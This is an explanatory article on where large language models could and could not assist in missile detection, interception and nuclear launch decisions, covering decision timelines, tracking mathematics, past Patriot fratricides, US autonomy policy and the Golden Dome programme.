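# Large language models in missile defence and nuclear decisions: what they can do and what humans must decide

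## From missile launch to response: the steps, the time and who decides

Missile defence and nuclear command both respond to the launch of a ballistic missile. Missile defence tries to destroy the missile or its warhead in flight. Nuclear command warns a country's leaders, helps them decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons, and sends their decision to the forces. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry nuclear warheads between continents in about half an hour, so there may be only minutes to complete both tasks. Computers have done part of this work for decades, and large language models (LLMs) are a newer candidate for some of it. These AI systems are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text, code or actions in response to instructions.

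Could an AI model help if a nuclear missile were flying towards the United States? A question much like this became a point of dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2025 and 2026. It cannot be answered as it stands because it combines several questions. It could mean whether the model could spot the missile, guide an interceptor to it, tell the president that the attack is real, or pick the targets for a counterstrike against the country that launched it. "Help" could also mean anything from drafting a summary to giving an order.

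### Nine steps

It is easier to ask the question once for each of the things that people and machines would have to do:

1. Detect a launch. Infrared satellites register the heat of the rocket's engines.
2. Track and classify the object. Sensors follow it, and computers estimate where it will land and whether it is a warhead, a decoy or debris.
3. Propose an interception. Software works out which interceptor could reach which object, and when.
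4. Fire the interceptor.
5. Judge whether an attack is under way. Warning crews and their commanders weigh the sensor data and any intelligence, and state how confident they are.
6. Advise leaders on responses. Commanders set out the options and their likely consequences.
7. Decide on a counterstrike.
8. Transmit the order. A command centre turns the decision into a coded message and sends it to the forces.
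9. Carry it out. Missile, submarine and bomber crews check the message and launch.

Steps 1 and 2 serve both missile defence and nuclear command. Some of the warning and tracking radars that support nuclear command also support US missile defence, according to the *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service. Steps 3 and 4 are only for missile defence, and steps 5 to 9 are nuclear command. The steps are only roughly in time order. Interceptor crews would be busy with steps 3 and 4 while commanders were at steps 5 and 6, and step 5 continues for as long as new data arrive.

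The consequences of a mistake also differ between steps. A crew that fires an interceptor at a harmless object usually wastes only the interceptor. A mistake at step 9 can't be corrected, because nobody can recall or disarm an ICBM or a submarine-launched missile after launch, as Knight-Boyle (2025) notes in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists.

### Early warning and launch on warning

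Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the US military's name for the people and systems that warn leaders, support their decisions and carry their orders. By some estimates it includes 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. All of them have to satisfy what Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order. Fast procedures help ensure that the weapons work when ordered, but the locks, codes and second opinions that guard against use without an order take time.

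The first step is early warning, in which satellites, radars and their crews detect a missile launch and report it. The US Space Force's Space-Based Infrared System, a group of satellites, would detect the heat of a large rocket almost immediately. Ground stations pass the data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) estimates that the engines of a Russian ICBM burn for only four to seven minutes. After that, the warheads coast through space and ground radars take over much of the tracking. Five large radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, have a range of about 3,000 miles. Knight-Boyle estimates that they could detect an ICBM around ten minutes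 after launch, depending on where it was launched.

The United States' warning system compares two kinds of sensor that work on "different physical principles", a practice called dual phenomenology. An infrared sensor responds to heat and a radar to reflected radio waves, so whatever causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other at the same place and moment. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind gave a false indication on one day in a thousand. If the errors were independent, both would do so on only one day in a million. The calculation depends on that independence. Two good sensors that feed one faulty computer can still produce a false alarm, and *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) recounts that a defective chip caused one during the Cold War.

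Nuclear planners care about these minutes because US ICBMs stand in fixed silos and may be destroyed if the president waits for the enemy's warheads to land. Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. The idea is about as old as the sensors. In 1959 the science adviser Jerome Wiesner observed that detecting a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its own missiles before the Soviet ones destroyed them. The first warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Planners added launch on warning to the US nuclear war plan and official weapons policy in the Carter and Reagan years (National Security Archive, 2019).

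Sources define "launch under attack" differently. Hays uses it for a launch after the first nuclear detonations, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, uses it for a launch before the incoming missiles destroy their targets, which is launch on warning in the sense above. The US government does not say how far its plans rely on launching on warning, launching after the first detonations, or riding out the whole attack before responding. Hays writes that the plans contain elements of all three and that the vagueness is deliberate, so that no adversary can count on a slow response.

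### How the minutes go

The time a president would have for step 7 is a matter of subtraction:

decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + conference) − (order + launch)

The first bracket covers the steps needed before the president can choose, and the second covers those needed afterwards for the ICBMs to leave their silos before the warheads arrive.

The first column of figures below follows a minute-by-minute estimate for a Russian ICBM attack published by Blair, who was a researcher at Princeton and co-founded the disarmament movement Global Zero. The second column is for a missile launched from a submarine near the US coast. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) puts that missile's flight time at about 15 minutes, half the ICBM's. The other durations in the second column come from Blair's ICBM estimate, except where he or Knight-Boyle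 has given a shorter one.

| Minutes | ICBM from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight | 27 to 30 | about 15 |
| Detection by satellite (step 1) | 1 | 1 |
| First assessment by warning crews (steps 2 and 5) | 3 | 3 |
| Getting the president and advisers on the line (step 6) | 5 | 5 |
| Briefing on the threat and the options (step 6) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Identity check and launch order (step 8) | 3 | 1 |
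| Crews authenticate the order and prepare (step 9) | 2 | 2 |
| All selected ICBMs leave their silos (step 9) | 5 | not counted |
| Left for the decision (step 7) | 7 to 10 | about 2.5 |

For the ICBM, ten minutes go before the decision and ten after it. With the first warheads landing at minute 27, that leaves seven.

All these figures are estimates, but the flight times are the most certain because they can be calculated from the launch point, target and path. Outside analysts reconstructed the procedural figures, and the result for the submarine is calculated from those reconstructions. Other sources give different figures for the time left to decide in the ICBM case. The Congressional Research Service reports a common estimate of less than ten minutes. Blair wrote in 2018 that in some high-threat situations the briefing might shrink to 30 seconds and the time to deliberate to six minutes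 or less. Lewis estimates two to three minutes at best, after allowing time to rule out a false alarm.

The time between the president's decision and the launch is uncertain too. Blair's timeline allows ten minutes between the decision and the last ICBM leaving its silo, but a year earlier he had written that as many as 400 missiles could be launched in less than five. A 1975 Project RAND study, published by the National Security Archive, put Minuteman missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after the decision. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, give two minutes for the ICBM launch process and twelve for submarines, while Knight-Boyle gives two and about fifteen. Some of these estimates run to the first missile and others to the last, which explains part of the spread. But a disagreement of five minutes is nearly as long as the decision itself, and a single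 number for "the president's decision time" does not show this uncertainty.

In Blair's timeline, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president between minutes nine and ten, and the ground radars detect the missiles between minutes ten and fifteen. The first briefing would therefore rest on one kind of sensor. The radar data, which the warning system relies on for confirmation, would arrive while the president was already deliberating. A president who insisted on waiting for that data would have between two and seven of the seven minutes left.

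A submarine attack leaves even less time. At Blair's ICBM pace, the whole sequence takes 20 minutes without any deliberation, five minutes longer than the missile's flight. Even the faster figures leave only two or three minutes for a decision, and that is in time for only the first ICBMs to get away. The least certain figure in that column is the five minutes for reaching the president. Knight-Boyle writes that in a massive surprise attack the officer in charge would probably bring the president in immediately, and any minutes saved would be available for the decision. But an attacker can also shorten the flight. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing submarine missiles on flattened paths could have struck bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away in a time comparable to that needed for bombers to escape and ICBMs to launch. Striking hardened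 targets, such as missile silos, would have required a warhead able to manoeuvre.

These deadlines apply only to retaliation with silo-based missiles and with a command system that is still intact. US submarines at sea would probably survive, and in Blair's timeline they begin firing at minute 35 to 40, after the Russian warheads have started to land. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, acknowledge that a president can always wait and gather information, but add that in some circumstances waiting could leave the country worse off.

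### Who decides

In the United States, step 7 belongs to the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. This rule is called sole authority. The National Security Council first put it in writing in 1948, and the Defense Department restated it in 2024. The president may consult advisers but does not have to follow their advice, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Blair notes that the defence secretary only gives advice, and only if the president asks, although many people believe the secretary has to confirm the order.

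A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", which contains a book of prepared strike options. The president joins a secure conference, chooses an option or asks for a new one if there is time, and reads out a code from a card, the "biscuit". The code only confirms the president's identity. The Pentagon's command centre then sends a message of about 150 characters with the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews check the message's authentication codes against others in their safes. Each squadron of 50 ICBMs has five two-person crews, and a launch requires votes from two of them.

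Sole authority applies only to nuclear weapons. US interceptors carry no nuclear warheads, so it does not apply to steps 3 and 4, and who may fire an interceptor is a separate question from who may start a nuclear war.

Other nuclear states divide step 7 differently. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes a conflict they all face between keeping the weapons under political control and being able to launch even under surprise attack. In France the president decides alone. Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel lean towards collective decisions, even where the prime minister holds the legal power, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. The same article places Russia close to the American model, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* describes a Russian system designed so that no single person can issue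 the command, with codes held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and outsiders may not know how the system works. There is even less public evidence about China, but a military text from 2004 suggests that the authority lies with the Central Military Commission, or perhaps with its chair alone.

### Three different things called AI

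"AI" can refer to at least three kinds of software that could be used in this sequence, and these kinds have little in common.

A tracking algorithm keeps an estimate of where an object is and how fast it is moving. From the laws of motion it predicts where the next radar return should appear, compares the prediction with the actual measurement, and corrects itself by a fraction of the difference:

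new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

In the simplest case, the gain lies between zero and one, and it is higher when the radar is more precise. The result is a set of numbers with a margin of error, and engineers can check it against test flights with known paths. Many trackers use no machine learning.

Engineers train an image classifier on labelled examples, and it then gives each new image a score for every label in a fixed set. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes similar software for sensor data, which the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. A classifier like this can only choose among the labels it has, and it may be badly wrong about an object unlike any in its training examples.

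An LLM computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, adds one fragment, and repeats. Its output is open-ended, so people can ask it questions that a tracker or classifier can't handle, including those in steps 5 and 6 about what a pattern of launches means and what the president could do about it. This openness also makes an LLM much harder to test, because there is no short list of right answers and a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. Engineers can also combine trackers, classifiers and LLMs, for instance by letting an LLM call a tracker and summarise its output. The tracker's accuracy is then evidence that the numbers are right, but not that the summary is.

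Claims that AI can track missiles need to specify the kind of AI. Trackers and classifiers suit the steps nearest the sensors. Agahi argues, however, that deciding whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that a detection system may lack. An LLM can take in such context as text, but whether it can weigh that context reliably is disputed. Shanahan (2025), a US lieutenant general, treats computer vision, LLMs and autonomous agents as separate problems in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and judges LLMs too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. He was assessing the models of September 2025. Newer ones are considerably more capable, which weakens his criticism of brittleness more than his criticism of opacity.

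### Why capability does not settle authority

Capability is what a system can do reliably under stated conditions, while authority is the right to make a decision and the duty to answer for it. US nuclear command already separates the two, even without AI. The president can order a launch but cannot fire the missiles, because the command centres hold the unlocking codes and the launch crews, who have no authority to decide on a launch, turn the keys. The commander of Strategic Command surely knows the strike options better than any president does, but has no right to choose among them. Shanahan finds the same division in official doctrine, which uses "nuclear command and control" for the exercise of the president's authority and "NC3" for the means.

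If a model judged attacks correctly in every test anyone could devise, that would be strong evidence that it could do step 5. It would be a good reason to let commanders see its assessments, and perhaps to worry about commanders who ignored them. It would not show who should decide at step 7, because that decision also involves how many people to kill in reply, whether to wait, and what the country is trying to save. Someone must also be accountable for the decision afterwards, and software cannot be voted out or put on trial.

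Still, a president with seven minutes to decide depends almost wholly on what others show or tell him, so whoever prepares the briefing at step 6 shapes the choice at step 7 without holding any authority over it. Blair reports that officers call this "jamming" the president. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the US strategic forces, who said that the procedures had pushed presidents towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Software that ranks the options could have the same effect, and its influence could be harder to notice than that of a general on the telephone.

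Governments broadly agree that humans must keep control of nuclear decisions, but *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that states have not clearly defined which specific actions this covers. It plainly covers step 7, but whether it also covers a warning crew's confidence report at step 5, or the order in which a briefing lists the options at step 6, remains open.

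## Using AI to detect, track and shoot down missiles

Software already does most of the work in steps 1 to 4, and some weapons can complete all four without further human action. This software consists of trackers, classifiers and optimisers, not language models. Whether an LLM would improve on them depends on what each step requires and how quickly it must be done.

### From a heat signature to a track

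Rocket exhaust shines brightly at infrared wavelengths that the lower atmosphere largely absorbs. In an image taken from orbit at those wavelengths, the ground is dark and a rocket above the thickest air is a bright point. A detection program subtracts the expected background from each image and flags any pixel above a threshold. Wildfires, gas flares and sunlight on high clouds will exceed a low threshold, but a high one will delay the detection of real missiles. Random noise can also cause false detections. If it pushes one pixel in a million over the threshold, a sensor with a million pixels will show about one false point in every image. The program therefore waits until a point has lasted for several images and moved as a rocket would. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Golden Dome Missile Defense System, With Todd Harrison*, Harrison, an analyst at the American Enterprise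 Institute, estimates that detecting a launch and starting a track takes around 30 seconds.

To turn the points into a path, most trackers use some version of the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It follows the predict-and-correct rule described above and calculates the gain from two uncertainties:

gain = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction (its standard error squared) and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose a tracker puts a warhead 1,000 km along its path, moving at 7 km/s. One second later the warhead should be at 1,007 km, give or take 3 km. A radar then measures 1,009 km, give or take 1 km. P is 9 and R is 1, so the gain is 0.9 and the new estimate is 1,007 + 0.9 × 2 = 1,008.8 km. The variance of the new estimate is (1 − 0.9) × 9 = 0.9, which is smaller than both P and R. The filter then predicts the next second, adds some uncertainty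 for what its equations leave out, and repeats. A real tracker does this for position and velocity in three dimensions, which takes a modern processor well under a millisecond.

When several objects are in view, the tracker also uses these numbers to work out which report belongs to which object. In the example, the radar's figure was 2 km from the prediction, and the typical gap would be √(9 + 1), or about 3.2 km, so the match is plausible. A report at 1,020 km would be four times the typical gap away, and the program would probably start a new track for it. When there are many objects, the program looks for the set of pairings with the smallest total mismatch, or keeps several possible sets until later reports rule some out. Software combines satellite and radar reports into a single track in this way, after converting them to the same coordinates and clock. A matching mistake can merge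 two objects into one or create a track for an object that doesn't exist.

How far ahead a tracker can predict an object's path depends on how the object is moving. A warhead coasting through space moves almost entirely under gravity, so a good track gives its impact point minutes in advance. A rocket under power may change its acceleration, and a hypersonic glide vehicle, which steers through the upper atmosphere, may turn. Trackers account for these changes by running several models of motion at once and giving more weight to whichever best fits the latest data.

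### Decoys and the choice of interceptor

After its engines burn out, a missile can release several warheads along with decoys. In the vacuum of space a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so a defence system can't tell them apart by their tracks alone. Classifiers use other clues, such as temperature, the rate of cooling, the strength of the radar echo, and how the object spins or wobbles. Each clue changes the odds that an object is a warhead. If one of ten objects is a warhead, the odds that any given one is the warhead start at 1 to 9. A reading that is four times as likely from a warhead as from a decoy raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 per cent. A second clue, equally strong and independent of the first, raises the probability to 64 per cent.

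Neural networks can find patterns in these signals that no engineer thought to specify. But nobody outside the attacking country has many recordings of its real decoys, so engineers train the networks largely on simulations and their own side's test flights. The attacker can also design new decoys to defeat the networks, or disguise the real warhead by putting it inside a balloon. More computing power doesn't solve this problem unless the sensors detect some difference between the warhead and the decoys.

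The last calculation before firing is which interceptor to send at which object. If each interceptor has a probability p of destroying its target and the results are independent, n interceptors all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.7, for example, one interceptor would miss 30 per cent of the time and two would both miss 9 per cent of the time. *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), a discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says the US currently has 44 interceptors against ICBMs. If the defenders fired two at each object, they could engage 22 objects. But if every missile released one warhead and nine decoys that the classifier couldn't tell from the warhead, 44 interceptors would be enough for only two missiles.

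A crew with enough time to fire one interceptor, see whether it hit, and fire a second only after a miss will use 1.3 interceptors per target on average, instead of the 2 used by firing both at once, with the same chance of success. Deciding which interceptor to fire at which target also gets complicated quickly, because ten interceptors that could each reach any of ten targets can be assigned in ten billion ways. Optimisation programs find good assignments without trying them all.

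An LLM could support each of these tasks without replacing the program that performs it:

| Task | Software that does it now | What an LLM could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect a launch | Background subtraction, thresholds, motion checks | Search past reports for similar readings |
| Join reports and predict the path | Kalman filters, matching algorithms | Answer operators' questions about a track |
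| Tell warheads from decoys | Statistical and neural-network classifiers | Write simulations of new decoys for tests |
| Assign interceptors | Optimisation programs | Draft and compare defence plans beforehand |
| Fire | Fire-control computers with preset rules | Look for gaps in the rules; reconstruct events afterwards |

### The cost of delay

A warhead travelling at 7 km/s covers 630 km if the defenders wait 90 seconds. It covers 35 km while an LLM takes five seconds to respond, and 140 km while one reasons for 20 seconds. The tracker can predict where the warhead will be in five seconds, so a five-second delay doesn't make the interceptor miss by 35 km. But the delay leaves the interceptor less flying time, so it can reach fewer targets.

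That loss is largest for interception in the boost phase, while the rocket is still burning. Harrison estimates that a modern solid-fuel missile burns for about three minutes. He subtracts 30 seconds for detection and up to 30 for a human decision, even if the unit's commander already has the authority to fire, which leaves the interceptor 120 seconds to reach the missile. He assumes an orbiting interceptor can change its velocity by 6 km/s, so its reach is at most 6 × 120 = 720 km. On these assumptions, the United States would need about 500 interceptors in orbit to keep one within range of any launch site.

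By his figures, even a few seconds change the number of interceptors needed in orbit. The area an interceptor covers grows roughly with the square of its reach, so the number needed falls by the same factor. An extra five seconds of delay would cut the reach to 690 km and raise the number needed from 500 to about 545. Removing the 30-second human decision would extend the reach to 900 km and cut the number to about 320. These results are rough because they ignore the time the interceptor takes to accelerate, but they show why engineers want to automate this decision. Harrison calculates that stopping 100 missiles launched together, with two interceptors for each, would take 200,000 interceptors in orbit. By the same scaling, an instant decision would reduce that number by about 72,000.

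Interception in mid-course, while the warhead coasts through space, is less hurried. Harrison estimates that an interceptor would have 15 or 20 minutes to reach its target, so a delay of five or even 30 seconds matters little. About 2,000 interceptors in orbit would keep 100 within range of any launch. However, defenders who wait until mid-course also have to deal with decoys.

An LLM is too slow for any part of the final approach. If the interceptor and warhead close at 10 km/s and the guidance computer corrects the interceptor's course ten times a second, they come a kilometre closer between corrections. If an LLM took five seconds to respond, the computer would make 50 corrections in that time.

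### Why an LLM fits better outside the fire-control loop

The objection that LLMs are too slow is the easiest to overcome, since smaller models on faster chips may well answer in a fraction of a second. A harder objection is that an LLM could improve little inside the loop. Mathematicians have proved that no other linear method gives a smaller average error than the Kalman filter if the equations of motion are linear and the size of the errors is known. Where those assumptions fail, as with manoeuvring targets and decoys, a small network trained on sensor data is a more natural tool than a large one trained mostly on text.

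Fire-control engineers also need to know the longest time a program can take and the full range of outputs it can produce. They can establish both for a tracker, but an LLM's response time varies with the length of its answer, and a small change in its input can change the answer in ways that nobody has tested. At a forum in December 2025, Kathy Warden, who heads Northrop Grumman, said that governance should treat fire control differently from flying an uncrewed aircraft, although companies already use AI for flying (transcript in Reagan Foundation, *Defending the Homeland*, 2025).

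Outside the loop, people have time to check an LLM's output. An operator could ask which objects only one sensor has reported in the last minute, and the model could turn the question into a database query. A wrong query might leave out the object that matters without any warning, so the display should show the query and the underlying records beside the answer. Before a crisis, a model could draft plans for placing radars and ships, and planners could test them in a simulation.

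Current LLMs may matter most in missile defence for the software they write. An LLM can take an hour to write a better tracking program without slowing the program itself, and engineers can test the code against recorded flights before anyone relies on it. The Pentagon is preparing for more AI-assisted programming. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that its guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. An LLM could therefore have a large influence on which objects an interceptor hits, even if the LLM isn't running during the attack. Its mistakes would be in the code, so testing that code independently is as important as any rule about who authorises a launch.

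### Weapons that already fire by themselves

Navies and armies have used automatic defences for decades because some attacks leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is a ship's last defence against missiles. A missile flying at the speed of sound crosses the final two kilometres in about six seconds. Once the crew switches Phalanx to automatic, it searches, tracks and fires without further orders.

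Aegis, the combat system of US Navy destroyers and cruisers, lets officers set rules in advance that combine features such as a target's speed, height and heading. Depending on the mode, the system recommends a shot, or fires at any object that matches an active rule unless someone stops it. The US Army's Patriot system, which defends bases and cities against aircraft and ballistic missiles, can also either wait for the operator to approve each launch or fire unless the operator intervenes. Engineers call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

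The best-known failures of these arrangements also involved Patriot. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The next day, an American F-16 pilot's instruments indicated that a radar was targeting him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

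The British board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the criteria for that class were too broad, given the weapons Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had focused on generic threats and not prepared them to spot false alarms. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement.

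US Central Command's investigation concluded that the Patriot unit had mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. According to later accounts, the system was in automatic mode, so an order to ready the launchers was enough to fire the missiles. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between units, and the largely automatic operation, in which crews learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

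The same task force credited Patriot with success, confirmed or probable, against all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. The system therefore did its main job well but did badly at leaving friendly aircraft alone, partly because it had so many chances to make a mistake. The task force pointed out that Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. If the software made only one fatal mistake per million observations, two million observations would still have led it to shoot at two friendly aircraft. A test with a few thousand flights would probably not have revealed such a rare error.

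A person approved the shot at the Tornado, so human approval alone did not protect the aircraft. The missile crew had no independent information to check the classification against, and little time to look for any.

### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's current published policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2012 definition referred to a "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops the word "human". Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change". In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that wrote the 2012 version, called the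 revision the first major update since then.

The directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and Horowitz stressed that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. Developers must test each weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who tries to defeat it. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before deployment. The under secretary for research and engineering takes part in the first review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews in urgent cases, and Human Rights Watch has asked the Pentagon to limit these waivers.

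Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the exemption covers operator-supervised systems that attack objects, not people, to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations and their personnel. It also covers the defence of crewed platforms. The Department of Defense's 2012 version had a similar provision for "local defense". Phalanx on a crewed ship and Patriot at a base fit this description. An orbital interceptor that protects a continent by hitting a missile over another country is hard to describe as local defence, so it would probably need the reviews. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing and human judgment.

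CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defence 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews from then on. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the memorandum aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned against shortening tests or reducing commanders' ability to exercise judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that other congressional Democrats worry that the administration wants to weaken safety procedures and human input.

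Analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. CSIS argues that the definition should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike, even if the missile itself is quite simple. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. The CSIS proposal makes sense for missile defence because the command software selects the target long before the interceptor's own sensor detects anything.

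### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, may be the largest test of these rules. The order called for protection against attacks by Russia and China as well as by smaller powers, but the first stage is narrower. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that this stage would connect existing defences by 2028. It would protect against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". A second stage, with newer technology, would follow by 2035.

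Orbital interceptors are still prototypes. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027. The command software is further along. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) describes two large tests of the links between sensors and weapons, one of them at White Sands in New Mexico in June. It also reports that a group of nine companies is guiding the network's development. Golden Dome's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that the system had "passed with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) adds that details are scarce. Without the scenarios, error rates or number of decoys, outsiders can't tell how much the tests prove.

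The programme's cost and funding are also uncertain. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, and the Congressional Budget Office at $1.2 trillion over twenty. The two figures describe different systems, since the budget office costed one that would carry out the whole of Trump's order. The Pentagon refused the office's requests for briefings. Guetlein warned in August that failing to agree on funding for 2027 could endanger the programme. In November, Senate appropriators proposed an extra $9.4 billion, while the White House asked Congress to allow $5 billion more under a temporary budget, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*.

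Senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system, as Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported in September, but they rarely say what kind of AI they mean. Guetlein has been clearer about automation, saying that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and would become more automated as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme and agree that nobody could approve thousands of shots one by one. But they object that Guetlein did not say who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take alone, or what happens if an adversary learns what triggers the change.

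One proposal is to write the rules in advance. Its proponents cite Israel, where a radar detection can set off public sirens with no person involved. The comparison supports rehearsal and clear rules, but a false interception does more harm than a false siren because it destroys something rather than sending people to a shelter.

Dan Karbler, a retired lieutenant general who led the army's missile defence command, wants to give the authority to fire to the lowest possible level. That would save time and still leave a person in charge of the shot. But Harrison estimates that even that person needs 15 to 30 seconds, so delegating to a junior officer has quite different effects in the boost phase from delegating to a machine.

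### Is automatic interception in space low-risk?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has argued that it is. In a podcast interview reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described a case that he had put to Anthropic during their negotiations, in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. The article calls the response a "counterattack", but Michael was describing an interception, not a strike on China. His argument has four premises:

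1. The defenders have only about 90 seconds.
2. A human operator may be unable to pick out the target by eye.
3. The target is attacking the United States.
4. The interception happens in space, where it endangers little else.

He concluded that letting the system act by itself would carry a low risk.

The 90 seconds are realistic for some interceptions. On Harrison's figures, a solid-fuel missile burns for about 150 seconds after it is first tracked, so if an interceptor needs 60 seconds to reach it, 90 seconds remain for everything else. However, a missile from China would take far longer to reach the US mainland, and mid-course defences would have many minutes. The example also involves hitting a hypersonic weapon "in space", which would usually have to happen soon after launch, close to China. A hypersonic glide vehicle spends much of its flight inside the atmosphere, and Harrison notes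 that space-based interceptors would burn up if they went after targets low in the air.

Michael is right that people can't identify a distant missile by eye, and operators already read symbols that trackers and classifiers produce instead. This limit is a good reason to use those programs, but not a reason to use a language model. Humans can also keep authority when time is short, because a commander can switch on an automatic mode for a stated region and period, as a ship's captain does with Aegis.

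Most of the risk is that the target may not be attacking. In its first minute or two, a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like an ICBM, because both climb and accelerate and only later reach different speeds. Countries and companies now make more than 250 orbital launches a year. If an automatic system watched 250 launches a year and mistook one in a thousand for an attack, it would fire at a harmless rocket about once every four years, possibly one carrying astronauts. Launch notices and lists of known launch sites would reduce the danger, but the rules couldn't exempt every announced flight, because that would give an attacker a reason to disguise a missile as a space launch.

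Boost-phase interception also happens near other countries' territory, and it may break the rocket but leave the warhead intact. Because a missile gains much of its range in the last seconds of its burn, stopping it slightly early can make the warhead fall hundreds or thousands of kilometres short. A warhead fired from China at the United States could land in Russia or Canada. Interception could endanger a third country without its consent, though it might still be the right choice when the alternative is a nuclear explosion in an American city.

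Debris is a smaller problem if the system has identified the target correctly. An ICBM's warhead doesn't travel fast enough to stay in orbit, so most of its fragments fall back within the hour. If the system mistakes a satellite for a warhead and destroys it, the fragments can stay in orbit for decades. China's destruction of one of its own satellites in a 2007 test left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. A one-kilogram piece that hits another satellite at a relative speed of 10 km/s carries 50 megajoules, about as much energy as 12 kg of TNT.

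The remaining danger is that leaders who fear an American first strike could take an unexplained interception over their territory, or a sudden switch to automatic mode, as a sign that one has begun. A defence too weak to stop a full attack may be strong enough to stop what survives a first strike. If a country with 400 warheads fires first at a shield that can stop 50, 350 get through. If an American strike destroys 90 per cent of the warheads beforehand, only 40 remain, and the shield can stop them all. Leaders would be more fearful still if the same interceptors could hit their early-warning satellites.

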